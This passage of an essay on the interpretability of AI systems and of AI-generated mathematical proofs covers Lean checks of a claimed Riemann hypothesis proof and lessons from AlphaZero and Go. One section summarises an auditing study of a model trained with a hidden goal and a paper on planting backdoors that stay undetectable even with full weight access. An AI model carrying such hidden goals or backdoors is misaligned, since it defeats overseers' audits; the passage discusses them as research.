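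### Telling "not yet" from "never"

Pierucci and colleagues suggest three signs of a xeno-representation: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results. These are sensible signs that researchers don't yet understand something, but they can't show that it is impossible to understand. The multiplication networks would arguably have shown all three signs until somebody tried a different transform.

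A good explanation of a model should let people predict what it will do with new inputs and what will happen when someone changes part of it. A plausible label for a feature isn't enough, because the feature can match a recognisable property of the input and still have little effect on what the network goes on to compute. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues that found this.

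A failure to understand an AI system is harder to interpret than a success, because people may have looked in the wrong way, just as they may have when they search for a short program and don't find one. Three kinds of evidence would help.

The first is how quickly explanations improve as they get longer. A short explanation accounts for most of the behavior of the gas and the addition network. If the best explanations of a large model improved only in proportion to their length, until they were almost as long as the model, Yampolskiy would be right about that model in a way that mattered. Researchers could measure this for existing explanations and check whether the results get better or worse as models grow.

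The second is how well the methods work when the answer is known. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. Some of the successful teams relied heavily on the training data, so this was only partly a test of interpretability. But if researchers hid many mechanisms of different kinds and sizes in models, they would learn what their methods tend to miss. If a method nearly always found a certain kind of mechanism, finding none in a new model would be good evidence that the model had none.

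The third is proof, which exists for some networks that people have designed to be unreadable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows how the person who trains a certain simple type of network can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way of changing its output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can detect the backdoor in a feasible amount of time, even if they can see every weight, just as somebody with the gigabyte file can't find the seed. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like this by accident.

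## Whether people can understand what AI systems produce

People can often use what an AI system produces without knowing how the system works, just as they can follow a colleague's proof without knowing how her brain found it. But some recent AI proofs have been almost as hard to read as the networks that wrote them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. OpenAI claimed to have found a case in which they do, with an outside force acting on the fluid. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

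The AI-drafted manuscript has 166 pages. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, mathematicians believe the proof is correct, mainly because OpenAI also wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. But in the weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford University said it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

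### The proofs of October and November

On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that they fell into 372 groups and came from a model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs in *On mass-produced math*. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

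One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of shapes defined by equations. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that the result had made his own work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. The Russian newspaper AiF relays his comments, and a second Russian summary adds that nobody had yet verified the proof.

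On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and warned that his account of them "might make zero sense".

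### What the checks established

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had tried it and got the same result.
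3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is very strong evidence, and few human proofs are checked as thoroughly. Only the first check depends on human judgment, and a flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement would pass all the others. The first check was unusually easy here because the statement was already in the library. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined ten earlier results, also stresses that people still have to establish what a formal statement means.

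At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that nobody had documented a serious error in the Riemann proof. The explanations of it in ordinary mathematical language had not yet had a full independent review. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "We don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so something people can't understand isn't a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Whatever we call Alpöge's code, people had verified the result but did not yet understand it.

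### Whether the difficulty lies in the result or the writing

A proof may be hard to read because the mathematics is hard, the writing is bad, or readers have not had enough time. People have already rewritten some of the AI proofs from 2026, which helps distinguish these causes.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof, about four pages long, though it relies on published theorems. They call part of the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" because it used many prime numbers where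 one is enough.

One of these mathematicians, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by what he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". This is roughly the length of the shortest hint from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. An expert could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible hints, so he proposes something like

difficulty = 2^k + t

where t is the time the expert needs once they have the hint. A 10-bit hint replaces about a thousand attempts, and a 30-bit hint about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hint might begin with "look for a counterexample", which takes only one bit because the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers guesses that the whole hint would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He admits that the measure needs more work. For example, a short hint can be very surprising,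 and he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture himself.

The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. The manuscript had 49 pages. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University found the manuscript horribly written, and said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page. The proof uses techniques that Radziwiłł helped develop, so most mathematicians would need a much longer explanation than he did.

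In a third case, a mathematician decided not to check an AI-generated manuscript on how moving fluids amplify magnetic fields, because it made "a simple idea difficult to understand". Instead, he rewrote the argument from scratch for *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo* (2026). He calls current models rather lazy because they don't try to simplify a strategy once they have one that might work.

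Researchers have also begun to measure how AI and human proofs differ. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much of a Lean proof consists of intermediate claims that the proof doesn't need. This redundancy was 0.071 bits per proof in OpenAI's projects, 0.028 in human research code and 0.015 in Mathlib. Cutting unnecessary claims may not remove every difference, though. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. It cited earlier results in which AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as closely as they resembled human ones, and in which the two were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

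### Shortening the Riemann proof

Alpöge first claimed that a written version of his proof would take more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. But Alpöge also predicted that the proof "will be massively simplified, likely immediately" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

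He was right within a week. Volunteers had tried deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this could remove only about 8%. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Sernau said he had replaced definitions with what they stood for, looked for shortcuts in the long proof that resulted, and then organised the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

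So the length of the first version was a poor guide to the complexity of the proof, and even 76,000 lines is only an upper limit on that complexity. A person could also read the whole first version. At ten words a line, it would have about 174 million words, a tenth of what somebody could read in 40 years. But Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that shorter code isn't necessarily easy to understand. Sernau's team also released a longer version, with about 300,000 lines, that they designed to be more readable.

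Mathematicians do have an outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. Prove that certain sums over prime numbers can't grow too large.
2. Show that they would grow larger than this if the hypothesis failed in one direction.
3. Use a known symmetry to rule out failure in the other direction.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind, but the bound depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Root.cz describes two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing.

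Bad writing therefore seems to explain much of the trouble with the unit distance, quasi-Riemann and magnetic field proofs. But people may have rewritten these proofs first because they were the easiest. Nobody appears to have published a similar rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof or the Hodge result. It is too early to tell for the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the first to check the code, told Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians will need years of work to understand it.

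### Fifty years with the four colour theorem

Mathematicians have had much longer to digest the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their strategy is easy to follow:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
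2. Make a list of arrangements of countries, such that this map must contain at least one of them.
3. Show that if the map contains any arrangement on the list, either four colours are enough after all or a smaller map also needs five.
4. Both contradict step 1, so no map needs five colours.

The simplest arrangement is a country with three neighbours. If we shrink the country to nothing, four colours are enough for the smaller map that remains. The neighbours use at most three of them, so the country can have the fourth when we put it back. Most arrangements are far more complicated. Appel and Haken listed almost 1,500 and needed a computer to check them. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes how mathematicians only gradually came to trust the result.

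In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and produced their own. They used the same strategy with a list of 633 arrangements, and needed only 32 rules, instead of more than 300, to show that every relevant map contains something on the list. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify from beginning to end.

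Nobody has yet found a proof of the four color theorem short enough to check by hand. Mathematicians understand the strategy very well, but their only explanation for why none of the 633 arrangements causes trouble is that a computer checked them. Good writers have worked on this proof for decades, so the remaining difficulty probably comes from the theorem, or at least from the only strategy that has worked. The same could be true of part of the Riemann proof.

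### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Been Kim's experiment with chess grandmasters tested more directly whether people can learn what a machine has discovered. Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint later published in *PNAS*.

To find the concepts, the researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with those it considered and rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger in the preferred lines and involved as few of its internal numbers as possible. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

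Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and their improvements ranged from one to five extra correct answers. Together, they got 11 more right out of 52. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. No control group practised on unrelated puzzles. Because AlphaZero's choice counted as the correct answer, the players could have improved their scores just by learning that it tends to choose unusual moves.

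Larger studies of the game of Go support the same conclusion. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that human play became significantly better after programs overtook people. Players also tried new moves more often, and a larger share of those moves were good. An earlier study by Shin and others linked the improvement to programs that players could run themselves, which show the moves they predict will follow. If that link is right, seeing a program's reasoning helped players more than seeing only its moves.

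People have used a machine's discovery against another machine. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program learned a strategy that made KataGo lose large groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help.

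### Steps too large for people

Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' own "Move 37" moment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoided this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. AlphaGo estimated that a person would play the move about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

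*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (February 2026) argues that some strategies can't be broken into steps small enough for people to follow, and gives move 37 as an example. If this is right, better writing and more time won't always help, because any explanation of such a strategy would include a step too large for anyone to follow.

The claim is false of AlphaGo if taken literally, because a child could carry out any single step of its program as a card game, though there are far too many steps to get through. A more defensible version is that some strategies have no explanation whose steps are both small enough to grasp and few enough to get through. Suppose a move is good only because it turns out slightly better in 10,000 different continuations, for a different reason in each. A player could check any one continuation, but no short explanation would cover all the reasons.

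Move 37 doesn't seem to be like this. Professionals soon explained in ordinary Go terms that AlphaGo gave up territory at the edge in return for influence over the centre, where it could use its other stones. This explanation doesn't prove that the exchange was worth making, and few players would have found the move by reasoning this way beforehand. But players can recognise the idea and look for it in their own games. Professionals have also learned from Go programs to play other moves that teachers used to discourage, such as invading a corner very early.

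How large a step people can take also depends on their training. In Go, a beginner has to work out a corner position stone by stone, while a professional sees at a glance who is ahead. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts learned them from examples, without needing the ideas broken into small verbal steps. So a strategy that is too large a step for today's players may not be for those who grow up studying it.

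The chess results can't rule out the more defensible version, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, which removed the ones people were least likely to understand. Go players have improved, but the best programs still beat them easily in normal play, and some of what those programs do may have no manageable explanation. But move 37 is a poor example of this, because people learned something from it almost immediately.

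### Relying on results without understanding them

*Automation Without Understanding* raises the concern that institutions may come to rely on results that nobody understands, even where people could understand them if they tried.

Mathematics already shows how AI systems could produce work faster than people can understand it. A computer can check a Lean proof in hours, but rewriting it for people may take an expert months. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts from October in one day. If each needed a month of an expert's time, they would take about 60 years of work. Superinteressante reports that the mathematician Terence Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't manage the other three alone. In a lecture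 that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

People can build on results they don't understand. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended his method to a wider class of functions. Root.cz reports that the new code passed an independent check but relies on three outside theorems, and that somebody still had to confirm that the code stated them correctly. Until mathematicians have worked through both proofs, anyone who uses the extension will be relying on two layers of work that nobody fully understands.

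In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean limit the harm from not understanding a proof, because a valid proof stays valid when someone applies it to a new problem. Few other fields have an equivalent. Suppose a hospital adopts an AI-designed rule for setting doses of a drug because the rule did well in a trial. If nobody knows why the rule works, nobody can say whether it will be safe for patients unlike those in the trial. A few months of research might provide the answer, but while the patients are doing well, the hospital has little reason to pay for it.
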